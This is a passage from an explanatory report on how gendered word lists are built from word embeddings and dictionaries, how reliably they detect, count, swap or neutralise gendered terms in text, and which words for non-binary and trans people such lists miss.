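The shuffled line puts "father" and "mother" at the same end, so it no longer separates female from male. The correct line does separate them, but a word's position on it doesn't show whether the word is gendered. The surname of Noah Syndergaard, a baseball pitcher for the New York Mets, lies further towards the male end than "baseball" does. A masculine word list built from the extremes of this embedding would include his name.

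Shuffling does not always weaken the leading line. It strengthened the line for pairs about social class, such as richest-poorest, and made no significant difference for lists of names. Antoniak and Mimno conclude that researchers should test each list against alternatives and publish the words along with their reasons for choosing them.

Van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, repeated the work at the University of Amsterdam. They wrote their own code because the original was not public, and asked Antoniak for settings missing from the paper. Their version of the *New York Times* vocabulary had 109,713 words instead of 162,998, and they could not find out why.

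Van der Togt and colleagues reproduced most of the results. The six female lists again gave inconsistent scores, and shuffling again spoiled the gender direction, this time putting "she" and "his" at the same end. But some shuffled lists produced a stronger leading line than the ordered ones. The original paper had also found that two lists are harder to tell apart when their words are similar, with a correlation of −0.67 between similarity and the strength of the leading line. In the Goodreads reviews, that correlation was nearly absent or slightly reversed. The replication is good evidence that the findings did not come from a programming error, but it used the same texts and seed lists, so it does not extend the findings to other lists.

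### Different pairs, different answers

Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, used the ten pairs one at a time on the Google News embedding. They asked whether each pair would put the same word on the same side, and compared three ways of scoring the lean:

- the word's cosine with one member of the pair minus its cosine with the other
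- a similar subtraction that leaves the word vectors at their original lengths
- the balance of female-leaning and male-leaning words among its 100 nearest neighbours, which Gonen and Goldberg had proposed

They report agreement as kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

| Comparison | Cosine difference | Original lengths | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
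| The ten pairs with each other, on 320 occupations | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Singular and plural of the same occupation | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Scores and correct gender, on 26 animal words | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Scores and stereotyped gender, on 58 character traits | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

The second method classes "surgeon" as male when measured with she-he and female when measured with woman-man. The first method, with she-he, classes "surgeon" as male and "surgeons" as female. All ten pairs agreed on only about a quarter of the occupations under the first two methods, and on fewer than 15 per cent under the third. Capitalisation also matters, as gal-guy and Gal-Guy agreed hardly better than chance, with a kappa of 0.03.

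Geometry explains much of this disagreement. The difference vectors of two pairs have an average cosine of 0.5, which is very high for an embedding but still corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Suppose one pair points along (1, 0) and another along (0.5, 0.87), with female positive. A word at (0.2, −0.3) scores 0.2 on the first and 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.87 × 0.3, or about −0.16, on the second, so it is female by one pair and male by the other. Two directions 60 degrees apart give opposite labels to a third of randomly placed words, for a kappa of about 0.33. The best kappa for occupations, 0.45, is not much higher.

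The animal words are the most relevant test for anyone building a list, because words such as "hen", "rooster" and "lioness" are gendered by definition. Half of the 26 are female and half male, so kappa can be converted back into a count. With she-he and the cosine difference, the program got 20 right. With female-male it got 14, one more than expected from guessing. The program was 92 per cent accurate on the crowd's words, but people asked to name gendered words probably think of the clearest ones first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that words like "lion", which can mean the male or the whole species, caused some of the errors.

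Word pairs found by arithmetic are no more reliable for finding counterparts. Zhang and colleagues took 550 pairs unrelated to gender, such as apple-apples, and had the program complete "man is to apple as woman is to". It gave the second word of the pair in 22 per cent of all cases and in 76 per cent of those involving plurals. "Man" and "woman" have such similar vectors that swapping one for the other barely changes the result, so the program returns a close neighbour of the word it started with. The words in a pair found this way may therefore differ in number rather than gender, or barely differ at all.

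### Stable scores can still mislead

*Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* reaches a milder conclusion. The researchers used 23 gendered pairs and two training programs, which they ran on Wikipedia articles and on two Reddit forums. They trained each embedding 32 times, changing only the random numbers that the training starts from. For most words, the scores hardly changed between runs. The 23 pairs were also acceptably consistent, as measured by Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that psychologists use to check whether the questions in a test measure the same thing. Values of 0.7 or more usually count as acceptable.

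This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, but both findings can be true. Alpha rises with the number of items. If *k* pairs produce equally variable scores with an average correlation of *r*,

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the scores from 23 word pairs have an average correlation of only 0.1, the reliability of their average is 2.3/3.2, or 0.72. The average can therefore be dependable even though any two pairs often disagree. This is a reason to use many pairs instead of relying on she-he alone, but averaging doesn't remove a stereotype that all the pairs share.

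The choice of scoring method remained a problem. The same three methods that Zhang and colleagues compared ranked words similarly overall, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.92, but for most individual words they differed on which pairs gave higher scores. The choice of training program explained 43 per cent of the variation in their agreement.

Rare words have less stable scores because the program has fewer sentences to learn from. When the embedding was trained again on Wikipedia, about 0.01 per cent of the 10,000 most common English words had poor reliability, compared with about 0.1 per cent of the full vocabulary. Both shares are too small for chance variation in training to be the main reason that embedding-derived lists contain nonsense. Extended lists such as the one from 2016 still need extra care, because the classifier took its additions from outside the common words. Antoniak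 and Mimno also cite earlier work in which changes to the training text affected rare words more.

A word's number of senses, by contrast, made almost no difference to reliability. Several senses can still make a word's position misleading, because a static embedding blends them into one vector, and 32 training runs on the same text will produce much the same blend each time. Suppose, as a simplification, that the vector for "colt" is the average of its uses. If the young horse lies at −0.6 on the male side, the pistol at 0, and one use in four refers to the horse, the word ends up at −0.15. It looks almost neutral in every run, although one of its senses is male by definition.

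### Do contextual models remove the difficulty?

A contextual model gives "colt" a different vector in a sentence about horses than in one about guns, which avoids blending the two senses. It also raises the question of what a word's vector in one particular sentence should show.

In "She is a plumber", the word "plumber" refers to a woman, so a model that represented the sentence perfectly would move the word towards the female side, even though "plumber" has no gender in its meaning. The position would show referential gender, and a list-builder who took it for lexical gender would be wrong. One possible test is to change the pronoun and see whether the word's position changes, on the theory that "plumber" should move with the pronoun and "aunt" should not.

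Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, found a model in which that test would fail. They trained a Dutch version of BERT from scratch and used a classifier at successive stages of training to find the boundary between female and male words, which became clear after about 20 passes through the training text. But in short sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber"), the vector for the occupation often stayed on the male side. The model did far better with stereotypical combinations than with unexpected ones, so a word's position could reflect a stereotype as strongly as it might reflect a definition. Klein and colleagues tested a single model on short, artificial sentences, so longer passages or larger models may behave differently.

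Grammatical gender can also affect a word's position. Klein and colleagues describe a 2019 study of German and Italian in which nouns for objects lay closer together than their English translations did if they had the same grammatical gender. In such languages, the word for "table" or "spoon" may lie closer to "he" or "she" for reasons unrelated to men or women. Pronouns can also be awkward reference points. Dutch "zij", for example, means both "she" and "they".

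Larger language models have a gender direction too. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) applies the 2016 method to four of them, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and again finds that one direction dominates. Its researchers checked the direction by using it to predict the gender associated with first names. Like the 2016 check, this tests only female against male, so it doesn't show whether a word is gendered by definition or by stereotype. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) combines the two kinds of gender, defining gender as whatever a model infers from explicit signs such as pronouns or implicit ones such as stereotypes. That definition is sensible for controlling a model's bias, but a vector built from it can't be used to determine which kind of gender a word has when compiling a word list.

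*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, a study of models that process both pictures and text, comes closest to following Antoniak and Mimno's advice. The researchers took the model's internal vector for each small patch of an image, found the 20 nearest words on a gendered list, and scored the balance of male and female words among them. The main list has 21 words for each gender. To check that the method did not depend on those words, they repeated the analysis with 28 role nouns and pronouns for each gender, and again with about a hundred first names for each. Shuffling the gender labels on the list removed 98 per cent of the signal.

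These checks show that the score depends on gender, but not that it depends on meaning, and several of the study's own results suggest that it doesn't. When the researchers gave a model the words "nurse", "florist" and "librarian" without a picture, all three leaned female, and more strongly in the model's later stages of processing. Changing a construction worker's hat to pink in a picture cut the male signal by about half.

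In another test, the researchers built a gender direction from the average difference between the female and male words on a list. They removed this direction from the model's internal vectors for pictures of people whose gender was not visible, then asked the model to guess each person's gender. The share of nurses it called female fell from 65 to 30 per cent. The test used only 20 pictures per occupation, but it suggests that a direction built from words like "wife" and "husband" also includes the stereotype that nurses are women.

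Asking a model directly, instead of measuring its vectors, also gives unstable answers. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) reports that changing a prompt's framing, for example by making it obvious that the question was about gender, changed the pronoun a model chose in roughly half of the test cases. In one case, the preferred pronoun of Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, changed from "he" to "they" for the same person. Llama-3.1-8B was much less sensitive to the wording.

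## How are the lists used to find gendered terms in text, and how often do they go wrong?

Most software that searches text for gendered terms looks up each word in a list instead of using word vectors. This is fast and lets anyone see why the program flagged a word. Some errors come from gaps and mistakes in the list, and others happen because the program ignores the sentence around the word.

### Matching words step by step

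A typical program works through a text like this:

1. Split the text into words and drop the punctuation. The programmer has to decide whether "ex-girlfriend" is one word or two.
2. Put everything in lower case, so that "She" at the start of a sentence matches "she".
3. Look for phrases such as "younger brother" before single words, so as not to count the same brother twice.
4. Look up each remaining word as it stands, and try its singular only if that fails. A program that strips every final "s" first will turn "his" into "hi".
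5. Count the matches, replace them, or show them to an editor.

A search for gendered terms can fail if the text has already been cleaned. Programs that analyse the topic of a text often delete "stop words" such as "the" and "on". Pronouns usually count as stop words, so a search of the cleaned text for "he" and "she" would probably find neither. Seaborn and colleagues found 6,152 different words in the English part of a collection of requests to voice assistants, but only 4,940 after they removed stop words and cut words down to their stems.

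### The 2016 seed list on forty words

Here is an invented paragraph with several traps in it:

> The chairman asked Dr King to man the station while a policeman looked for the lioness. She had frightened the deer, and two waitresses had seen her near the monastery. That evening he rang his younger brother and his mum.

A program that follows the five steps with the 218-entry list from 2016 flags 12 items: "chairman", "King", "man", "She", "deer", "waitresses", "her", "monastery", "he", "his" (twice) and "younger brother". The list has "waitress" but not "waitresses", so the program finds the plural only by trying the singular. Eight of the 12 items are gendered in the text, so precision is 8/12, or 67 per cent. The text has 11 gendered items, so recall is 8/11, or 73 per cent.

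| Word | Error | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| King | False alarm | It is a surname, and lower case made it look like the monarch |
| man | False alarm | Here it is a verb meaning "staff" |
| deer | False alarm | The list includes it by mistake |
| monastery | False alarm | It names a building, not a person |
| policeman | Miss | The list has "salesman" and "congressman" but not this word |
| lioness | Miss | The list has only "lion" |
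| mum | Miss | The list has only "mom" |

Editing the list would fix five of the seven errors, but not "King" and "man", because both words belong on the list. A part-of-speech tagger, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, would label "man" as a verb here and raise precision to 8/11. Ignoring capitalised words in the middle of a sentence would remove "King", but it would also lose the "Aunt" in "my Aunt May".

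"Chairman" counts as correct because "-man" is masculine, but some organisations use the title for a woman. Counting it as neutral lowers precision to 7/12 (58 per cent) and recall to 7/10. The paragraph has unusually many words likely to cause errors, so these figures are a poor guide to ordinary prose, where pronouns make up many of the matches and cause few errors. The 2016 study did not measure how well its list works on running text.

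### Counting

The simplest use of a list is to count how often a text mentions women and men, as Zhao and colleagues did with "he" and "she" in a billion words. Studies look for between two and about 120 gendered expressions, according to *Inferring Gender*, Bartl and Leavy's 2022 workshop paper on their dictionary program.

The choice of list can change the answer even for forty words. The last row of this table uses the lexicon of masculine, feminine and neutral terms from *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*.

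| What the program counts | Masculine | Feminine |
|---|---|---|
| Only "he" and "she" | 1 | 1 |
| Every item that is gendered in the paragraph | 6 | 5 |
| Every word in the 2026 lexicon | 8 | 3 |

The 2026 lexicon does better than the seed list on this paragraph, with precision and recall both at 9/11, or 82 per cent. It includes "policeman" and "waitresses" and leaves out "deer" and "monastery". But it still counts "King" and "man" as masculine, and it lacks "lioness" and "mum". All four errors make the masculine share too high, so the lexicon finds nearly three times as many masculine terms as feminine ones in a paragraph where the numbers are almost equal. Errors can also raise the feminine count. The lexicon lists "miss" as a feminine title, so a program that ignores case would count "I miss you" as a mention of a woman.

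### Swapping

If a text mentions men more often than women, a program can balance it with counterfactual data augmentation. The program copies the text, replaces each listed word in the copy with its counterpart, and trains a model on both versions. "The waitress called her brother" then appears alongside "The waiter called his sister", so "waitress" and "waiter" occur equally often and in the same contexts.

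Pronouns are the first difficulty, because they don't pair off one to one.

| Feminine | Masculine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| she | he | She left. / He left. |
| her | him | I saw her. / I saw him. |
| her | his | I found her coat. / I found his coat. |
| hers | his | The coat is hers. / The coat is his. |
| herself | himself | She hurt herself. / He hurt himself. |

A table with one counterpart per word has to pair "her" with either "him" or "his". With "his", "had seen her near the monastery" becomes "had seen his near the monastery", and with "him", "her coat" becomes "him coat". The same problem occurs in the other direction, because "his" can become "her" or "hers". The usual remedy is to give each of these words two rows in the table and use a part-of-speech tagger to choose between them.

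Swapping also changes every word that the list wrongly flags as gendered. A simple table would turn the first sentence of the paragraph into "The chairwoman asked Dr Queen to woman the station". If first names are left unchanged, swapping can produce sentences such as "Mary lost his keys".

In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Word Embeddings using Explicit Gender Free Corpus*, Hargrave describes a 2019 variant by Hall Maudslay and colleagues, who used 124 pairs. Instead of copying the text, their program swaps words in place with 50 per cent probability, which avoids filling the training text with near-duplicates. They also swapped first names for others used about equally often. This greatly reduced, but did not eliminate, the grouping of stereotyped words that Gonen and Goldberg had found in corrected embeddings. They also found that the grouping survived the original method of copying and swapping.

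Balancing the training text may not help when a model has already learned from a much larger body of text. Jentzsch and Turan took seven public models of the BERT type and trained them further to rate film reviews. They used the original reviews, reviews without gendered words, and reviews in both a male and a female version, repeating the last two with each of their three word lists. Of the 63 resulting models, 57 rated male and female versions of the same review significantly differently, 41 in favour of the male version and 16 the female. Removing or balancing the gendered words made little difference. The size and design of the original model mattered more, which suggests that most of the bias came from its earlier training.

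### Rewriting into neutral wording

A program can also replace gendered words with neutral ones, as Hargrave did with Wikipedia text before training an embedding on it. He collected 77 pairs from the 2016 files and the lists by Zhao and colleagues, leaving out animals and bad matches such as "beard" and "toque". He merged each pair into one artificial word, so every "he" and "she" became "he_she".

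After training, Hargrave gave "he" and "she" the same vector as "he_she", plus one extra number, 0.1 for the masculine word and −0.1 for the feminine one. Words outside the pairs and the list of first names got zero. A word such as "nurse" is therefore exactly as close to "he" as to "she", whatever the text contains. But the stereotyped words still grouped together, and the method generally reduced this grouping less than earlier methods had.

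Hargrave's method has the same problem with "King". He also merged common first names into one artificial word, but he had to leave out seven (Duke, Prince, Baron, Guy, King, Queen and Princess) because they were also in the gendered pairs. He had put the whole text in lower case, so the name King was replaced with "king_queen", just as the royal title was.

Gender-neutral text for people to read must also be grammatical. Replacing "she" with "they" in "she was late" gives "they was late", so the program must change the verb too. It also needs different rules for different kinds of words. According to Bartl and Leavy, the extended version of the Neutral Rewriter handles both feminine forms ("actress" becomes "actor") and words ending in "-man".

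False alarms do more damage when a program replaces words than when it only counts them. A program that replaced "man" with "person" and "king" with "monarch" everywhere would also change the verb "to man" and the surname King.

### Flagging words for an editor

Checkers avoid this damage by leaving the decision to a person. unified's *retext-equality* is a free plugin that compares a text with a set of rules. Each rule lists phrases to avoid, and most also suggest replacements. The rules cover disability and condescension as well as gender. In the documentation's sample text, the plugin flags "obviously" and advises avoiding the word but suggests no replacement. Volunteers add rules by editing a data file and writing a test for each.

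*alex*, a program by Titus Wormer, applies these rules to whole files. It suggests "garbage collector" for "garbageman" and "proprietor" for "landlord". It skips words in quotation marks, on the assumption that the writer is mentioning them, not using them. Its instructions include a false alarm, in which it warns about "pop" in the sentence "A message for this sentence will pop up" and suggests "parent", because "pop" is an informal word for a father. "Man the station" would probably trigger a similar warning, since the plugin's rules also cover "man".

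Other warnings correctly identify a gendered word but suggest a replacement that may not suit the sentence. For "We've confirmed his identity", *alex* proposes "their". That works if the writer doesn't know who the person is, but "his" is right for a particular man who uses "he". For "he", it suggests "they" or "it", though most people would be insulted to be called "it".

The rules would make a poor gender-term table, though they were not written as one. They label "masterpiece", "fellowship", "workmanship" and even "freshwoman" as male. They suggest "guillotine" for "hangman", "senator" for "statesman" and "mentor" for "hero". An editor can ignore bad suggestions, but a program that applied them automatically would change the meaning of some sentences.

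The phrase "he or she" is fair to women and men but leaves out people who are neither, so whether it deserves a warning is a matter of opinion. *alex* accepts such pairs unless the user turns on a setting called "noBinary". But the plugin flags them by default in the version documented by Socket, a site about software packages.

Users of *alex* can switch off a single rule, or exempt one paragraph by adding a comment. When it runs automatically on a shared project, it can also warn only about newly changed lines. Features like these are necessary because people stop reading warnings that are often wrong. According to the documentation, the program "isn't very smart" and people are much better at the job.

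### Scoring what language models write

Researchers also use lists to measure how gendered a language model's own writing is. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* defines a term ratio for each of its three categories:

term ratio = number of terms in the category / total number of words

In the forty-word paragraph, the lexicon gives a masculine ratio of 8/40, or 20 per cent, when the true figure is 15 per cent. It gives a feminine ratio of 3/40, or 7.5 per cent, when the true figure is 12.5 per cent.

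The study used this ratio to test a way of controlling the gender of a model's wording. The researchers looked for neurons, the computing units inside a model, that were much more active for one category of sentence (feminine, masculine or neutral) than for the others. They then asked Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) to rewrite sentences in one of these forms while the neurons for the other two categories were switched off.

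The measured effects were small. In one test, Qwen's feminine ratio rose by 0.17 percentage points, while its masculine ratio fell by 0.04 and its neutral ratio by 0.09. Sentences in that data set average about 20 words, so the rise amounts to about one extra feminine word in every 30 sentences.

Human judges saw a larger improvement. Two annotators rated 200 rewritten sentences made with the method and 200 made without it. One found that the method raised the share in the requested gender from 85.4 to 99.0 per cent, and the other found a rise from 86.9 to 94.4. They disagreed about whether the sentences kept their meaning. One thought they all did, while the other thought only 85.9 per cent did, down from 93.4 without the method. These samples mix the three target genders, so they don't correspond exactly to the ratios. But human judges can check whether each sentence came out right, which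 a ratio can't measure. For example, "The waiter lost her pen" adds one masculine and one feminine word to the count, which doesn't show that the two may not match.

The neutral category is the least reliable of the three. It includes "they" and "them", which usually refer to several people or things, so a paragraph about a football team or a box of nails will score as gender-neutral. It also includes "server", "staff", "individual" and "manager", so a high neutral ratio may mean that a model avoids gendered words, or just as easily that it was writing about offices. The researchers acknowledge that a keyword list may miss subtler forms of bias, which is one reason they added human judges.

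### Language models as detectors

A language model can use the whole sentence, so it may correctly interpret "Dr King" and "man the station". The 2026 study gives some indirect evidence on how well this works. It used Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, to write neutral versions of several thousand gendered sentences, which requires first finding the gendered words. With the best of several prompts, the model was right on 96 of 100 sentences that people had checked. Most of the errors came from neutralising too much, and few from missing gendered words.

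The test used only 100 sentences, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere between about 90 and 98 per cent. The researchers also chose the prompt because it did best on those same sentences, so the score is probably a little high. The best models of late 2026 are larger and newer than the one tested and would probably do better.

The winning prompt includes its own list of about a dozen pairs, with instructions to replace "uncle" and "aunt" with "relative", "waiter" and "waitress" with "server", and so on. The list pairs "her" only with "them", so a simple program applying it would turn "her coat" into "them coat". A language model can treat the pairs as examples and write "their coat". This is probably the best use of a short list today, since the list gives examples of gendered words and the model can handle the grammar and the rarer words.

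The same prompt also includes an instruction to replace adjectives and job titles that are only stereotypically gendered, such as changing "emotional woman" to "sentimental person". A detector with these instructions would mix gender associations with lexical gender, as some of the lists do. Anyone who wants only words like "aunt" would need to specify that in the prompt and check that the model complies.

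In *An LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Scalable Gender-Neutral Translation Evaluation*, Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2025) tested how well five language models judge whether a translation avoids stating anyone's gender. All five were more accurate when they labelled the individual phrases that refer to people before judging the sentence. The labels also let a person see why the model reached its verdict, which is normally an advantage of word lists over language models.

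Lists are still more consistent than language models, since a list gives the same answer every time, while *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* found that rewording a prompt often changed the pronoun a model chose. Lists also need very little computing power, even on billions of words. A sensible compromise is to use a broad list to pick out candidates and a language model to judge each one in its sentence. The model can remove false alarms like "King" but can't recover words the list missed, so the list needs high recall more than high precision.

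### When a match decides what happens to a text

Institutions have also used word matches to choose which research to review and which web pages to remove. None of the lists described below came from word embeddings or the 2016 study. Their makers wanted to find certain topics, and only some of the entries were gendered words. But the matching works in the same way and goes wrong in the same way.

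*Here are the words putting science in the crosshairs of Trump's orders* (*Washington Post*, 2025) reported that staff at the US National Science Foundation were comparing thousands of active grants with a list of keywords to find work that might conflict with President Trump's executive orders. The list included "women" and "female" as well as "trauma" and "barriers". A match led to further review but did not by itself cancel a grant.

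That same month, a Senate committee under Ted Cruz published a list of more than 3,400 of the foundation's grants that it accused of promoting left-wing causes. Reporters at ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, looked into why some of the grants were listed. One paid for a study of how mint plants evolved and spread between continents. As far as the reporters could tell, the committee had picked it because the application contained the words "diversify", describing the plants, and "female", describing a young scientist the project would support.

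"Female" is a gendered word in that application, so even a list with perfect precision would have flagged it. The mistake was to infer the subject of the research from a word that describes a member of the team. Improving the list cannot prevent this error, because the list can only be used to detect that a word is present.

Surnames caused errors as well. In March 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Pentagon had marked more than 26,000 images for removal in a purge of diversity content. They included pictures of the Enola Gay, the aircraft that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, apparently because of the word "Gay", though the pilot had named the plane after his mother. Some photographs of service members with the surname Gay were also marked. This is the same error as "Dr King", but here it could remove a person's picture from the public record.

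*These Words Are Disappearing in the New Trump Administration* (*New York Times*, 2025) lists nearly 200 terms compiled from government memos and other agency documents, including "women", "transgender", "non-binary" and "pronouns". Some documents ordered staff to remove the words from public websites, while others only advised caution. The newspaper also compared older and newer versions of federal web pages and found more than 250 where listed words had been removed or changed.

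Similar filters had already affected what language models learn. The data set C4, which Google researchers built from web pages in 2019 to train a language model, leaves out every page containing any entry on a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene" words. Staff at the image company Shutterstock had written the list to keep such words out of search suggestions. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, 2021) point out that the list includes "twink", a slang word for a slim young gay man, and that such a filter weakens the influence of online spaces built by and for LGBTQ people.

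In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) sorted a sample of 100,000 pages that the filter had removed into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 of the groups, with 31 per cent of the pages, were mainly sexual. Pages that mentioned sexual orientations such as "gay" or "lesbian" were more likely to have been removed than pages that mentioned racial or ethnic identities. The researchers also read samples of 50 removed pages and found that 36 per cent of those that mentioned "gay" and 22 per cent of those that mentioned "lesbian" were neither offensive nor sexual.

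If a filter removes a whole page for a single match, a small error rate per word becomes a much larger error rate per page. If the filter wrongly matches one word in 10,000, a page of 1,000 words has about a 10 per cent chance (1 − 0.9999^1000) of containing at least one false match, and a page of 5,000 words has about a 39 per cent chance. The risk is higher for a community whose everyday words are on the list.

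## Which words for non-binary and trans people are missing, and why?

Trans people have a gender that differs from the sex recorded for them at birth, and many of them are women or men. Non-binary people are not simply women or men, and many also call themselves trans. English has words for both groups, but the 218-word seed list from 2016 has hardly any of them. Its eight pronouns are all forms of "he" and "she". It leaves out "they" and neopronouns, which are pronouns such as "xe" and "ze" coined as alternatives to "he", "she" and "they". It includes "lesbian" and "lesbians", which refer to women, but it doesn't include "transgender", or any word such as "non-binary" for someone who is neither a woman nor a man.

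### How the 2016 procedure left them out

Bolukbasi and colleagues don't discuss these words, but their procedure explains most of the gap.

| Word | Where it probably dropped out |
|---|---|
| non-binary, two-spirit | The vocabulary filter, because of the hyphen |
| Mx. (a title that doesn't state a gender) | The vocabulary filter, because of the capital letter and the full stop |
| nonbinary, genderqueer, xe | The vocabulary filter, because they are too rare to be among the 50,000 most frequent entries |
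| transgender | The dictionary search or the selection by hand |
| they | The dictionary search, because WordNet has no pronouns |

The filter also removed "Mr." and "Mrs.", but this did less harm because "man", "woman" and many other words for men and women remained. There was no similar set of common words for non-binary people.

The dictionary search looked for 14 words in definitions, such as "female", "son" and "wife", all of which refer to women or men. It would miss "transgender" if the definition mentioned only "gender" and "sex", but would probably find "lesbian", which is hard to define without "woman" or "female". The researchers evidently added "he" and "she" by hand, and could have added other words the same way.

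The classifier could not add the missing words. Nearly all of its 218 examples of gendered words concerned women, men, or male and female animals, and the researchers labelled every other word in the filtered vocabulary neutral. If "transgender" was in that vocabulary, the classifier learned it as a neutral word and would probably have treated rarer words with similar vectors as neutral too.

Dictionary methods that use newer sources can have the same problem. If a dictionary defines "non-binary" as "neither male nor female", Bartl and Leavy's program counts one masculine and one feminine word and labels the term neutral, as it does "table". Their reference list does include "Mx." as the neutral counterpart of "Mr." and "Mrs."

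Some of these omissions are harmless for the 2016 study's purpose. The correction removes any lean towards "he" or "she" from unlisted words, which suits "they" and "transgender" because both can refer to people of any gender. But it does not suit "transwoman", a one-word spelling of "trans woman". If the embedding has a vector for that word and the list omits it, the correction places it exactly as close to "man" as to "woman".

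### No third place on the line

The 2016 method represents gender as a line with a female end and a male end, so adding non-binary words to it would not be enough. Seaborn and colleagues criticise this kind of work for always setting masculinity against femininity on a single scale. On such a scale, a word for a non-binary person can only fall near one end or in the middle, where "table" and "carpet" also belong.

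The published algorithm does accept sets of more than two words, because the researchers also had racial and religious bias in mind. The equalising step shows what would happen to a set of three. It gives all the words in a set the same content apart from gender, then looks at whether each word lies on the female or the male side of the set's average. Suppose the gender positions are as follows, with female positive:

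- woman: 0.60
- man: −0.60
- nonbinary: 0.06

The average is 0.02, so "nonbinary" lies 0.04 to the female side. The formula then stretches this difference to the same length as the difference for "woman", which gives the two words identical vectors. If "nonbinary" had started at −0.06, it would have become identical to "man". The step can put words at only two points on the line, one on each side of the average, so two of the three words end up identical.

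The algorithm also allows a plane instead of a line, and three words could then land at three separate points on a circle. But someone would have to find a plane that represents gender. Dev and colleagues, in their 2021 paper on non-binary people and language technology, tried to find a wider gender space of this kind. They ran principal component analysis on three groups of words:

- 12 binary words, such as "he", "she", "girl" and "boy"
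- 12 non-binary pronoun forms, such as "they", "them", "xe" and "zir"
- both groups together

The researchers conclude that the space from the third, combined analysis mostly follows binary gender. If it had captured gender as a whole, its result should have been close to the other two. They measured distance as 1 minus the cosine, so 0 means the same direction, 1 a right angle and 2 the opposite direction. The combined result was 1.48 from the binary one and 1.93 from the non-binary one.

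The figures may show the reverse. A distance of 1.93 means a cosine of −0.93, but the sign is arbitrary for lines found by principal component analysis, so −0.93 and 0.93 both mean that the lines are nearly parallel. If the study compared one leading line with another, the combined line is very close to the non-binary one, while the binary line, at −0.48, is much further away.

On either reading, the combined line probably doesn't represent gender. Dev and colleagues suspect it reflects how common the words are, and their non-binary group mixes "they" and "them" with extremely rare forms such as "xir" and "zey". The words also don't form natural pairs like she-he, where subtracting one word from the other would cancel everything except gender.

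### Rare words get poor vectors

An embedding learns a word from its contexts, and words for non-binary people appear in few. Dev and colleagues counted pronouns in the English Wikipedia of March 2021, which has 4.5 billion words and symbols. "He" occurred over 15 million times, "she" 4.8 million and "they" 4.9 million, but "xe" only 4,500 times, "ze" 7,400 and "ey" 2,900. Most of these rare occurrences were not pronouns, since "xe" was usually the name of an organisation and "ze" a Polish word.

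They also used a tool that estimates word frequencies from a wider range of texts. The next table gives its percentages as occurrences per million words, along with the nearest words in a GloVe embedding they trained on Wikipedia.

| Word | Occurrences per million words | Among its nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| he | 4,900 | his, man, himself |
| they | 3,160 | their, them, but |
| she | 1,820 | her, woman, herself |
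| transgender | 8.1 | lesbian, bisexual, gender |
| ze | 1.2 | ya, gan, zo |
| xe | 0.5 | xa, gtx, xf |
| nonbinary | 0.2 | genderqueer, cisgender, hitchhikers |

Some of the frequency estimates are unreliable. The tool estimates that "two-spirit", a term for some Indigenous North American identities, is nearly as common as "herself", probably because it combines the counts for "two" and "spirit".

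The vectors for "he" and "she" reflect their use as pronouns, but those for "xe" and "ze" do not. Adding "xe" to a list of protected words would therefore preserve a vector that mostly represents abbreviations. The vectors for identity terms are a little better. The neighbours of "nonbinary" include sensible words as well as "hitchhikers", and those of "bigender" include "pangender" as well as "eczemas".

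Some associations are hostile. Dev and colleagues compared words such as "man" and "female" with words such as "transman" and "genderqueer" and found that the first group was closer to pleasant words and further from unpleasant ones. The difference scored 0.916, where 0 means no difference. The adjectives nearest to "man" included "good" and "great", while those nearest to "transman" included "dishonest" and "careless". With so few examples, it is hard to tell how much of this comes from hostile writing and how much from noise. Either would harm anyone whose software relied on the vectors.

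Most of these words have weak links to occupations, the main concern of the 2016 study. "Doctor" has a cosine of 0.81 with "man" and 0.79 with "woman", but −0.06 with "transman" and −0.09 with "transwoman". "Transgender", which is far more common than "nonbinary", has stronger links to some occupations, with cosines of 0.53 for "nurse" and 0.39 for "doctor", but only 0.04 for "engineer". Near-zero values like those for "transman" can look like a lack of bias, but they may only mean that the embedding has learned little about the word.

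### Body words on the wrong list

The seed list also includes words that should not count as gendered, such as "beard", "menopause", "uterus", "womb", "prostate", "ovarian cancer", "prostate cancer", "testosterone" and "estrogen".

Bolukbasi and colleagues had a practical reason to list words about the body, since a listed word keeps its gender lean. They wanted to preserve links that seemed appropriate, and cite "she is to ovarian cancer as he is to prostate cancer" as one that survived the correction. All ten workers who judged that analogy accepted it. They call "uterus" "arguably gender-specific", but the exceptions they discuss do not include trans people, and their appendix states that only women breastfeed.

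The objection to defining words like "menopause" by gender is that a person's body does not determine their gender. Some trans men and non-binary people have a uterus and go through menopause, and trans women usually have a prostate. Bartl and Leavy say dictionaries may be biased against trans people when they define "menopause" with feminine words.

Someone who accepts the objection may still want a search engine to link "prostate" mainly with men, since most people who have one are men. But a program that treats such statistical links as definitions would count "He was treated for ovarian cancer" as mentioning both a man and a woman.

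Respondents to the survey by Dev and colleagues gave medical examples. An insurer's program might refuse a claim because the diagnosis does not "match" the patient's gender. If a translation program used masculine words for a non-binary patient who could become pregnant, a doctor might not ask about pregnancy before prescribing a drug. A table that marks "uterus" as female would give the insurer's program a rule for refusing such claims.

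### Programs that don't notice the pronoun

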